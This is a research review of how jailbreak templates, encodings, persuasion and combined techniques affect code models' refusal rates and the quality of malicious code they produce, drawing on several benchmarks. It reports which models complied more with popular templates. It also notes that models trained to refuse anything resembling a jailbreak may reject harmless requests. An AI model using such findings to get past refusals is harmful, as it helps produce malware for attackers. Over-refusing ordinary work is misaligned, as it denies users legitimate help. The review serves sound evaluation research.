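# Jailbreak prompts added to harmful coding requests: whether combining attack techniques makes code models' output more harmful

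## Harmful coding requests, jailbreaks and how harm is scored

A code model is a language model that people use to write software. Some code models, such as Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, were trained mainly on programs, while others are general-purpose chat models that also write code. The skills needed to write a backup script can also be used to write ransomware, so developers add refusal training, which trains the model further on examples of declining harmful requests. A person who wants malicious code can ask for it in plain words (a direct request) or use a jailbreak technique, which is any change to the prompt that might get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

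It isn't obvious whether jailbreak techniques, alone or combined, make the resulting code more harmful. A refusal produces no code, so a technique that turns refusals into answers should increase harm. But the technique also changes the prompt, and a model that has to decode a scrambled request or stay in character while it programs may misread the task and return code that doesn't run.

Jailbreaks do lower the quality of models' answers, at least outside programming. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced a rubric for scoring jailbroken answers, separated willingness from ability by giving jailbroken harmful prompts to a model without refusal training and jailbroken harmless prompts to a model with it. In both tests, techniques that raised willingness tended to lower ability. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless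 biology and mathematics questions with known answers, so they could mark each jailbroken answer right or wrong. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, and accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average drop on biology benchmarks of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

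Those figures come from questions and answers. The loss could well be larger on code, because one wrong line can stop a program from running, while an essay with one wrong sentence is still mostly usable. However, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave language models tools and malicious tasks, and found that the models could still work coherently over several actions when attacked with a simple jailbreak template from the chatbot setting.

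### Classes of jailbreak technique

Most jailbreak techniques fall into four broad classes, including role-play templates and rewording. Role-play templates place the request inside a fiction, a lesson or a job so that it looks justified. *JailBound* (2026), a framework for testing where models stop refusing, calls this "scenario nesting". Because a jailbreak template is a fixed text with a slot for any harmful request, it is the easiest technique to reuse. Rewording changes the phrasing of the request but keeps its aim, and sometimes a language model does the rewriting over several rounds.

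Encoding uses ciphers or odd formats that the model can still read to hide a request's meaning from simple filters. *JailBound* has a separate class for requests restated as code or structured data. That class is hard to define for code models because programmers' ordinary requests often take the same form. Persuasion leaves the request readable and argues for it with appeals to authority, evidence or emotion. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy for detecting jailbreaks, credits Zeng and colleagues with a list of forty persuasion techniques in thirteen strategies and condenses the relevant ones into six groups.

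These classes probably do not reduce quality equally. Encoding gives the model extra work before it can start on the program, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* singles out unusual encodings as having often appeared to lower the model's ability. A paragraph of persuasion should add much less work.

### Three meanings of "combined"

Papers use "combined" to mean three different things. A definition in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. It treats a jailbreak as a function $\tau$ that turns a base prompt $P$ into a new prompt $\tau(P)$. A direct request is the special case in which $\tau$ leaves $P$ unchanged.

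Adding one technique to a direct request $P$ gives $\tau_1(P)$. The simplest example is a template around a plain request, which some papers already call combining because the template and the request come from different sources. Stacking applies two or more techniques to one request. With two, the result is $\tau_2(\tau_1(P))$, which is still a single prompt. When a request is spread over several turns, each message can depend on the model's reply to the one before, so no single function of $P$ describes the series of messages.

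*JailBound* has a "compositional / hybrid" class that mixes the last two, and its example combines several tactics with shaping over many turns. If such an attack works better than a direct request, nobody can tell whether the extra techniques or the extra turns made the difference. To test the effect of combining techniques, researchers need to try each technique alone and the combination on the same requests. Having many prompts doesn't replace that comparison. MalwareBench has 3,520 prompts because its developers paired each of 320 requests with each of eleven jailbreak methods, which does not by itself combine any methods.

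*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a systematic review by Young and Moody (2026), is the most thorough survey of the available tests. It catalogues thirteen public collections of prompts for malicious code and sorts the prompts by turn structure and by style (direct, decorated with a jailbreak, or composed of harmless-looking parts). Ten of the collections use single messages only. Only MOCHA spreads requests over a conversation, and no collection combines that approach with explicit jailbreak templates. The classification also does not account for the number of techniques in a prompt, so one template and a stack of four both count as "jailbreak-decorated". The review can therefore show how much testing exists for jailbroken coding requests in general, but very little about stacking.

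Multi-turn and multi-step also mean different things here. A multi-turn request takes several user messages in one conversation, and the model may only reply between them. In a multi-step task, an agent (a language model that can call tools in a loop) takes several actions, possibly after a single message. The tasks that Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote are multi-step, each requiring two to eight distinct tools, although their paper sometimes uses "multi-turn" for the same thing. Decomposition, which splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, can happen in either setting.

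### Compliance times quality

Refusal and quality fit together in one equation. Suppose a judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, gives each of $n$ responses a harmfulness score $h_i$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a refusal and 1 for complete, working malicious code. Let $p$ be the share of requests that the model answers, which is 1 minus the refusal rate. Let $q$ be the average score of the answers alone, or quality given compliance. Refusals add nothing to the total, so the total equals the number of answers, $np$, times $q$. Dividing by $n$ gives

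$$\text{mean harmfulness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i = p \times q .$$

This is plain arithmetic, and it holds on any scale where a refusal scores zero. The StrongREJECT rubric builds the same idea into the score of a single response. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$z = (1-\rho)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $\rho$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer with a 4 and a 2 scores 0.5. An answer with the lowest rating on both scores 0 without being a refusal, so it counts as compliance and pulls $q$ down. The rubric suits prose better than programs, since code can look specific and convincing and still fail to run.

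The two factors can diverge. In a hypothetical example, a tester sends a model 100 direct requests for malicious code, then the same 100 with a jailbreak technique added.

| | Direct request | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 30 |
| Answers | 40 | 70 |
| Average score of the answers | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mean harmfulness | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The refusal rate has halved from 60% to 30%, so the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a study counts as answered, has risen from 40% to 70% if every non-refusal counts. The average response has become less harmful, even though a paper could report either change as a serious weakening of the model's safeguards.

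A technique raises mean harmfulness only when $p_1/p_0 > q_0/q_1$, where 0 marks the direct request and 1 the jailbroken one. In other words, compliance must grow by a larger factor than quality shrinks. Since $p_1$ cannot exceed 1, compliance can grow by a factor of at most 1.25 in a model that already answers 80% of direct requests, and any technique that reduces quality by more than a fifth will lower the mean. In a model that answers 5%, compliance can grow by a factor of up to 20, so a technique can raise the mean even if it makes the answers much worse. The same technique can therefore lower mean harmfulness for a permissive model and raise it for a strict one.

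$q$ can fall even if the technique did not damage the answers. Suppose instead that the 40 requests the model answered before still score 0.80, while the 30 newly answered ones, perhaps harder tasks, average 0.10. The average over all 70 answers falls to 0.50, though no answer got worse, and mean harmfulness rises to 0.35. To distinguish this from real damage, a study has to compare scores on requests the model answered both with and without the technique, or measure ability separately. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each of their malicious tasks partly for that purpose.

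When a paper reports all three terms, the equation can be used to check its tables. For GPT-4o working as an agent with a jailbreak template, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a refusal rate of 13.6%, an average score of 84.2% on the tasks it did not refuse, and an overall harm score of 72.7%. Multiplying the share of tasks not refused, 0.864, by 0.842 gives 0.7275, which matches the reported harm score to within rounding. The match need not be exact for agents, though. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that the judge marks a task as refused if a refusal appears at any point in the run, even after several tool calls. An agent can therefore receive part of the harm score before it refuses.

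The mean also describes one attempt per request, but a person who wants malware can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. An occasional refusal therefore does little to stop someone who keeps trying, and the quality of the best answer they get matters more than the average.

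### Why refusal rates from different test sets do not compare

Subtracting one study's refusal rate for jailbroken requests from another study's rate for direct requests does not reliably show the effect of the jailbreak, and the review by Young and Moody mostly explains why. They searched five databases up to 6 May 2026, added one collection after its lead author wrote to them, and recorded each collection's figures as published, without rerunning any test. The thirteen collections hold between 100 and 12,662 prompts. The lower figure is the total for JailbreakBench, where only about ten prompts ask for malicious code. Some collections have no formal scheme of malware categories, and others have schemes that do not map onto one another. To decide what counts as a refusal or a success, some developers relied on their own reading, some on language-model judges, and some on scripts that run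 the code and monitor its behavior. An 80% refusal rate on one collection is therefore not equivalent to an 80% rate on another.

Prompts also differ, less visibly, in whether they request code or information. A request to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records keystrokes, is for code, whereas an explanation of how keyloggers work must still be turned into a tool by somebody. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) argue from this difference that code models should refuse more readily than chat assistants, since a model that complies once can give the user a program that runs as written.

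Existing collections mix requests for code and requests for information in very different proportions. For *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), the same two authors had five language models label 3,133 prompts from four collections. The models labeled all 473 prompts from RMCBench, an early benchmark for malicious code, as requests for code, but only 130 of the 520 from AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests. They labeled 1,125 of the 1,820 prompts from CySecBench, the largest of the thirteen collections, as requests for information, even though all 1,820 had already passed a filter for phrases like "write" or "create a script".

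The mixture matters if models treat the two kinds differently, and Young and Moody report that they do. Across thirteen code-specialised models, they report a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points within the same model between information requests and matched code requests. They describe the models as "complying" with code requests at "substantially lower rates", but they also report that the models refused nearly all information requests, so they probably mean that the models refuse code requests less often. The numbers come from their own unpublished benchmark, which nobody else can yet check. The information prompts in their companion prompt bank all come from AdvBench, whose subjects include fraud, weapons and disinformation, while most of the code prompts come from collections about malware, so some of the gap may reflect the subject matter.

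Even a moderate gap between refusal rates for information requests and code requests would distort comparisons. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 95% of information requests and 40% of code requests. Its overall refusal rate would be 81% on a test set with three information requests to every code request, but the same model would score 54% if those proportions were reversed.

None of the thirteen collections reports Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. This statistic measures how much several judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Without it or a similar measure, a reader cannot tell how much a refusal rate depends on who did the labelling. Young and Moody also write that no collection has a human baseline for its automated judges. This contradicts their own entry on MalwareBench, whose developers checked their judge against 300 responses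 labelled by experts.

The two prompt banks do report kappa, 0.876 in the first and 0.767 in the second. But their judges were labelling the type of request, so these values don't measure agreement on whether a response is a refusal. Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when nearly every item falls in one category. If two judges each give the same label to 99% of items, they would agree on 98.02% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 98% yields a kappa just below zero. Refusal labels would have this problem for a model that refuses almost everything or almost nothing, so a study of such a model should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

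The choice of judge can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an average success rate of 68.3%, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions gave 26.8%. For attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data, the two figures were 96.0% and 2.7%. When the researchers read one model's final responses, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. In terms of the equation, keyword matching had recorded very high compliance even though quality was close to zero. The study did not validate its StrongREJECT-style judge against human ratings, and Llama 2 and Vicuna are old models,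 so the exact rates matter less than the size of the disagreement.

The number of attempts matters too. On Vicuna, one method led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after the researchers equalized the number of responses each could produce. That change also altered how one of the two methods searched.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly. They draw a parallel with medicine, where comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would not show which is better. Sending one model a direct request and the same request inside a template, an equal number of times each, comes close to meeting the first condition by design. Meeting the second still depends on whether the judge can distinguish working malicious code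 from a response that simply contains no apology.

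## The same request with and without a jailbreak template

Some models comply much more often with requests for malicious code when a jailbreak template is added, but others refuse more often than they refuse the plain request. Early comparisons of harmful requests with and without a template gave far more consistent results and suggested that templates were very effective. *Do Anything Now* (2023), which studied jailbreak prompts shared online, included a sample of 129 prompts from smaller communities. On questions about malware, the success rate rose from 8.7% without a template to 62.0% with one.

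### RMCBench

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for how well models resist requests for malicious code. The researchers collected 392 malware-related repositories from GitHub, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize what the code did, and edited the summaries by hand into 182 requests. The 80 Level 1 requests contain an openly malicious keyword, such as "virus" or "attack". The 102 Level 2 requests describe what the program should do without using any of the 83 keywords on the researchers' list. Level 3 puts Level 2 requests inside jailbreak templates from a public website that has since closed. Eleven models answered every prompt once.

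On average, the models refused 60.80% of Level 1 requests, 28.43% of Level 2 requests and 36.18% of Level 3 prompts. Average refusal was almost eight points higher with a template (Level 3) than without one (Level 2). Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that templates designed for GPT models remain effective on other models and can reduce their refusal rate, but in their table only five models refused less with a template, and six refused more.

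| Model | Refused, Level 2 (102 requests) | Refused, Level 3 (100 prompts) | Change (points) | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.43% | 69.00% | +40.57 | 6.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 18.63% | 55.00% | +36.37 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 44.12% | 76.00% | +31.88 | 4.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 35.29% | 56.00% | +20.71 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.14% | 47.00% | +3.86 | 0.6 |
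| Vicuna-7B | 1.96% | 5.00% | +3.04 | 1.2 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 3.92% | 3.00% | −0.92 | 0.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.82% | 3.00% | −5.82 | 1.8 |
| Mpt-7B | 36.27% | 28.00% | −8.27 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.61% | 52.00% | −17.61 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 22.55% | 4.00% | −18.55 | 4.1 |

The last column is not in the paper, but anyone can calculate it from the refusal rates. Even if templates had no effect at all, the two rates for a model would rarely be identical, because each comes from a limited number of prompts. The standard error estimates how large such chance differences typically are. For a rate $r_0$ measured on $n_0$ prompts and a rate $r_1$ measured on $n_1$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

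$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0} + \frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1}} .$$

Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty. For ChatGPT-4 the standard error is 6.9 points, so the rise of 20.7 points is three standard errors. By this test, four models clearly refused more with a template and two refused less. The other five may not have changed.

The average is much less certain than the individual results. The changes range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 41, so the average would probably be quite different for another eleven models. If these eleven were a random sample of models, the standard error of the average change would be 6.4 points, and the observed rise of 7.75 could easily be due to chance. RMCBench therefore shows that templates can make code models refuse more, but not that they generally do.

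The comparison also lacks matched pairs of the same request with and without a template. The 102 Level 2 requests and 78 available templates allow 7,956 combinations, and Chen and colleagues drew 100 at random to keep the levels similar in size. A draw of that size should include about 64 of the requests and 57 of the templates, so the two refusal rates describe overlapping but different sets of requests. Each template appears only 1.3 times on average, which is far too few to score it individually. A 36.18% refusal rate could result from 78 mediocre templates, or from a few that nearly always work and many that backfire.

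The drop from Level 1 to Level 2 is larger and more consistent, with all eleven models refusing Level 2 requests less often. Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing malicious keywords with a description of the function makes a request harder for models to refuse. However, they sorted 182 existing requests by whether a keyword appeared, rather than writing each request both ways. The requests without a word like "attack" may also be for less obviously malicious programs, so the wording probably explains only part of the 32-point gap.

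RMCBench also includes 191 prompts that contain malicious code and ask the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The models refused only 15.36% of the completion prompts and 7.29% of the translation prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that long inputs draw a model's attention away from safety, which would matter for templates too, since they make prompts much longer. But the percentages in their table on input length add up to 100 across the length ranges, so each must be that range's share of all refusals rather than its refusal rate. For completion, the shortest range has 65.68% of the refusals (111 of 169), which could be because most of the prompts were short. *Do Anything Now* examined the length of jailbreak prompts and found no conclusive effect on success.

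ChatGPT-4 labelled each of the 5,203 responses as a refusal, as malicious, or as unclear, a category for useless and off-topic output. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 269 by hand. ChatGPT-4 caught all 60 of the real refusals and wrongly counted five other responses as refusals, so the refusal rates seem fairly reliable. It did much worse with useless output, labelling 27 of 38 such responses as malicious. The overall accuracy in the paper is 96.2%, but ChatGPT-4's labels matched the researchers' for only 237 of the 269 responses (88.1%). The published figure can be reproduced by weighting the accuracy for each category by how often ChatGPT-4 chose that label. This gives little weight to "unclear", the category with the lowest accuracy, because ChatGPT-4 rarely chose it. Chen and colleagues did not report the check separately for prompts with templates, where odd role-play answers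 might be harder to label.

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), which introduced MalwareBench, criticizes RMCBench for relying only on templates and for using fairly early models. Young and Moody report that the average refusal rate fell from 60.93% to 39.92% with MalwareBench's eleven jailbreak methods. RMCBench's average therefore does not apply to jailbreak techniques in general.

### One template around all 182 requests

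*Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a true test. The paper is mainly about a different attack, but its baselines tested seven models on RMCBench's 182 plain requests, which JAWS-Bench later reused for coding agents, and on the same requests inside one popular jailbreak template. The success rate below is the share of all responses that the judge labelled as malicious, so refusals and useless output don't count as successes.

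| Model | Success, plain request | Success, with template | Change (points) | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus | 34.07% | 84.62% | +50.55 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.54% | 91.21% | +29.67 | 7.1 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 73.08% | 96.70% | +23.62 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 53.30% | 47.80% | −5.50 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 36.26% | 23.08% | −13.18 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 37.36% | 10.44% | −26.92 | 6.3 |
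| CodeLlama-13B | 50.00% | 11.54% | −38.46 | 8.7 |

Adding the template raised the average success rate only slightly, from 49.37% to 52.20%, but the rates for most individual models changed a lot. Qwen-plus complied with more than twice as many requests as before, while CodeLlama-13B complied with less than a quarter as many.

Claude 3.5 is the one model whose change could easily be chance. With 182 requests in each condition, its standard error is

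$$\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{182} + \frac{0.478 \times 0.522}{182}} \approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 points, which is about as large as the 5.5-point fall.

This formula treats the two sets of responses as independent, but both came from the same requests. A more exact test for matched requests uses only those whose outcome changed. If a model complied with $b$ requests only without the template and $c$ only with it, the difference is $b-c$ requests, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. Claude complied with 97 plain requests and 87 in the template, a difference of 10. That exceeds two standard errors only if fewer than 25 of the 182 requests changed outcome. The paper gives only the totals, so we can't tell how many did, but models often give different answers to the same prompt, and 25 would be a small number of changes. GPT-4 complied with 66 plain requests and 42 in the template.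 At most 108 requests could have changed outcome, so the difference of 24 is at least 2.3 standard errors.

Ouyang and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts only responses whose code matches the malicious function in the request. Each of the seven models moved in the same direction on this measure as on the looser one. For example, Qwen-plus rose from 31.87% to 79.12%, and CodeLlama-13B fell from 31.32% to 7.14%. The three large increases therefore did not come only from models agreeing to help and then writing something irrelevant.

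DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for both measures, although it was also one of the seven models tested. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 91 responses that it had already classified as malicious, and the labels agreed on 86 about whether the code matched the request. This check did not measure how well DeepSeek-V3 recognized refusals.

Three of the models were also tested in RMCBench, which allows a rough check on the results without the template. Combining Levels 1 and 2 in Chen and colleagues' table gives success rates of 54.9% for CodeLlama-13B and 39.6% for DeepSeek-Coder-7B, both within five points of Ouyang and colleagues' later figures. For GPT-4 the combined rate is 47.3%, 11 points higher than in the later paper. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies, or the two judges may have applied different standards. This gap between two measurements of the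 same plain requests is nearly as large as the change in GPT-4's rate when the template was added.

A standard error also reflects only chance variation in which requests a study uses and how a model answers them, not how the results would change with another template. Templates vary widely. In the *Do Anything Now* sample, the average success rate was 64.4%, but 16 of the 129 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a result from one setting cannot describe a family of attacks. In one of its experiments, the best of three templates succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. The results in *Smoke and Mirrors* are therefore good evidence about one template, but weak evidence about whether someone with a collection of templates could get more out of Claude 3.5 or GPT-4.

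### Newer models

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, repeated the comparison on ten models, including GPT-5. Here too, the figures are baselines in a paper about a different attack. They sent each model RMCBench's 182 plain requests, then the same requests inside a widely known role-play template, and averaged the results over three runs.

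| Model | Success, plain request | Success, with role-play template | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 59.89% | 63.37% | +3.48 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.38% | 12.45% | −2.93 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 60.26% | 55.13% | −5.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.84% | 8.24% | −6.60 |
| GPT-5 | 32.05% | 24.91% | −7.14 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.33% | 10.99% | −9.34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.47% | 53.66% | −10.81 |
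| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.18% | 58.24% | −15.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.84% | 10.99% | −16.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.92% | 0.92% | −26.00 |

The template lowered the success rate for nine of the ten models, by 9.7 points on average across all ten. Running the same 182 requests three times gives less information than running 546 separate requests, so a cautious test uses a sample size of 182. By that test, five of the falls exceed two standard errors, and the single rise does not. On 320 plain requests from MalwareBench, eight models complied less when the template was added, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same, and only Qwen2.5-Coder-32B complied more.

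Zhang and colleagues also ran RMCBench's Level 3 prompts, which use many different templates, and seven of the ten models complied less with these than with the plain requests. The two sets contain different requests, and this difference should favor the templates, because the plain set includes the 80 requests with malicious keywords, which the models in RMCBench refused far more often, whereas every Level 3 prompt contains a request without keywords. The real effect of the templates on these models is therefore probably worse for the attacker than the measured difference.

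These are still old, public templates, and the ten models include no Claude or Gemini. Gemini-2.0 was one of the three models that complied more in *Smoke and Mirrors*, so the newer results don't show that the effect has disappeared in later Gemini models.

### Why a template can make a model refuse more

Chen and colleagues suggest that the templates suit ChatGPT-3.5 because their writers mostly designed them for it. This is consistent with their table, where ChatGPT-3.5 shows the largest fall in refusal. It is also consistent with a preliminary test in which a Llama model, addressed as ChatGPT, first corrected its name. The researchers then changed the greeting for each model but left the rest of each template alone, so other details may still have suited only ChatGPT.

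But ChatGPT-4 comes from the same developer and refused much more often with the templates than without them. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, a template from the same website worked very well on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google but made GPT-4 comply less often. A template may well suit one particular model, but it is hard to predict which one from the developer alone.

Models that already complied with most plain requests don't explain why adding a template increased refusals. Zephyr-7B, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-13B refused fewer than 9% of RMCBench's Level 2 requests, so their refusal rates could rise a long way but hardly fall, which pushes the benchmark's average upward. But without these three models, average refusal rises from 37.3% to 48.4%, a bigger increase than when they are included. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, GPT-4 refused or gave useless answers to almost two thirds of the plain requests,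 so there was plenty of room for compliance to increase, but it complied less with the template.

Weaker models might also lose track of the task inside a long role-play text, which would lower the success rate without any refusal. This could explain the figures for small models in Ouyang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, since both report success rates without separating refusals from useless answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B may have refused nearly every request in the role-play template or answered many of them with nonsense.

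RMCBench does separate the two, and there, models losing track of the task cannot explain the large increases. DeepSeek-Coder-7B's refusal rate rose from 44% to 76%, and the judge was good at identifying refusals. Useless output was rare both without templates (1.8%) and with them (1.5%), although the judge missed most of it. *Smoke and Mirrors* also gives some indirect evidence. When CodeLlama-13B complied, its code matched the request 63% of the time without the template and 62% with it. For DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the share rose from 79% to 84%. These percentages are imprecise because only about 20 responses per model remain in the template condition, but they give no sign that the template confused the models.

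Ouyang and colleagues propose instead that code models have had special safety training. They noticed that CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B often agreed to help and then returned an empty function. But the looser measure counts empty functions as successes, so they cannot explain why that measure fell. Special training would also have to work mainly on requests in templates, because CodeLlama-13B complied with half of the plain ones. In RMCBench, CodeLlama-13B refused 30.66% of all prompts, while Llama-2-13B, a general model of the same size, refused 48.84%.

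The remaining explanation is that models have been trained to refuse prompts that use the template. Popular templates are public, so developers can add them to refusal training, and a model may then refuse any request inside one. If so, a popular template should work less well than an average one. Results for CodeLlama-13B give this some support. The model complied with 45% of RMCBench's Level 3 prompts, which use many templates, but with only 21 of the 182 requests (about 12%) in the single popular template that Ouyang and colleagues chose. Even if all 21 were among the 102 requests without keywords, it would have complied with only 20.6% of those. The two papers used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

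Training on known templates should also make newer models more resistant than older ones. The nine falls out of ten in Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. But DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-plus and Gemini-2.0 all complied far more often when the popular template was added, even though they date from 2024, when it had long been public. Their developers may not have trained against it, or the training may not have worked.

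A model might also refuse because the template gives away the user's intent, even if the model has never seen that template. A Level 2 request can look like an ordinary programming task because it lacks keywords that signal harm. Adding text that tells the model to ignore its rules makes the request look much more suspicious, which may make up for the missing keywords. The RMCBench figures fit this idea well. For all four models whose refusal rate clearly rose, the rate with a template lies between the rates for requests without and with keywords. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused 28% of requests without keywords, 69% of those in templates and 76% of those with keywords. Training on known templates could produce the same pattern, so these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

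In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found the same puzzle outside programming. They gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts, both plain and altered by known jailbreak techniques. Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the altered ones, and role-play and templates were one of the two most successful categories. But Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the altered prompts than to the plain ones. The researchers list three possible reasons, which their data cannot distinguish between: the models detected the jailbreak, the models failed to follow the altered prompt, or the automated judge failed to interpret a disguised answer.

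The paper's judge makes the small differences especially hard to interpret. In a comparison with human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. At that error rate, no model could have scored much below 38% in the main results, yet the overall rates were 11% and 19%. The judge must have made far fewer such errors on the benchmark's own responses, but the paper doesn't give separate error rates for plain prompts and prompts with an attack added.

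Maple and colleagues also warn that a developer can make a model look resistant by training it to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. RMCBench, *Smoke and Mirrors* and Zhang and colleagues' baselines do not test for this, but researchers could do so by putting ordinary programming requests into the same templates and counting the refusals. If a model refuses to write a sorting function that it would otherwise write, it is reacting to the template. If it writes the function but still refuses the malware, the request must play a part in the refusal. Adding newly written templates, which no developer could have trained against, would help show whether the model reacts only to familiar templates or to any instruction to drop its rules.

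## Whether the code that gets through is more harmful

A success rate counts a crude script the same as working ransomware, but MalwareBench also grades the answers. In its results, jailbreak techniques got more requests answered, but the answers scored lower, and on average the two changes roughly cancelled out. Results varied widely between models, and the average understates what someone can get by trying several techniques and keeping the best result.

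### MalwareBench's refusal rates

MalwareBench contains 320 handwritten requests covering 29 kinds of program. Its developers tried the requests with eleven jailbreak techniques on 29 models. Language models then scored each response for harmfulness, giving refusals 0 and answers 1 to 4.

In its abstract, *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* attributes the fall in refusals to "the combination of multiple jailbreak methods", but each prompt contains only one method, so the fall is not evidence about the effect of combining methods in one prompt.

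The paper also gives several different refusal rates.

| Where the figure appears | Models | Refused, direct request | Refused, with a technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Not split by type | 60.93% | 39.92% |
| Text | Trained specially for code | 70.56% | 51.50% |
| Text | General-purpose | 51.19% | 41.47% |
| Main results table | Not split by type | | 49.65% |

These figures can't all describe the same models. An average over two groups must lie between the groups' averages, whatever their sizes. The abstract's 60.93% for direct requests does, but its 39.92% is lower than both 51.50% and 41.47%, so it could only be correct for some other selection of models or techniques. The conference version of *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, published in July 2025, also gives 60.93% and 39.92% in its abstract.

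A fair comparison has to use the same models on both sides. Replacing 39.92% with the 49.65% from the main table would not make the comparison fair, because many of the models in that table have no result for direct requests.

### Twelve models tested both ways

Twelve models have results for both direct requests and jailbroken prompts. The averages below are calculated from these results and do not appear in the paper. Quality given compliance is the mean score divided by the share of requests answered.

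| | Direct request | With a technique, GPT-4o as judge | With a technique, average of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 61.12% | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Answered | 38.88% | 51.2% | 46.5% |
| Mean score (0 to 4) | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Quality given compliance (1 to 4) | 3.73 | 2.64 | 3.05 |

The techniques reduced refusals by 12.3 points if GPT-4o is the judge, or by 7.6 points on the average of the three judges. The abstract's figures imply a fall of 21 points. The mean score hardly changed, because the answers got worse as they became more common. With GPT-4o as judge, the two factors are

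$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{0.512}{0.3888} \approx 1.32, \qquad \frac{q_0}{q_1} = \frac{3.73}{2.64} \approx 1.41 .$$

Compliance grew by a factor of 1.32 while quality shrank by a factor of 1.41, so the mean fell slightly.

The quality score of 3.73 out of 4 for direct requests is very high. If the judges gave only whole-number scores, at least 73% of the answers must have received full marks, since each answer below 4 loses at least one point. When asked directly, these models mostly either refused or did the job properly. With a technique added, many more answers were weak or defective.

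The same reasoning limits how often the models could have produced code with the top score. At least about 28% of all responses to direct requests must have received it. For jailbroken prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, at most about 28% of all responses could have, even if all the others scored only 1. By that judge's scores, the extra compliance brought essentially no extra top-scoring code. Using the average of the three judges raises the upper limit to 32%.

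### How much the judges matter

A serious weakness of this comparison is that *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* does not say which judge scored the direct requests. The three judges gave the jailbroken responses of these twelve models mean scores of 1.21, 1.35 and 1.70. The techniques raised mean harmfulness by 0.25 if the judge that gave 1.70 also scored the direct requests, but lowered it by 0.24 if the judge that gave 1.21 did.

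The drop in quality among responses that comply is better supported. It appears with all three judges, including the one whose overall mean score is higher than the mean for direct requests. That higher mean must come from the judge counting more responses as answers.

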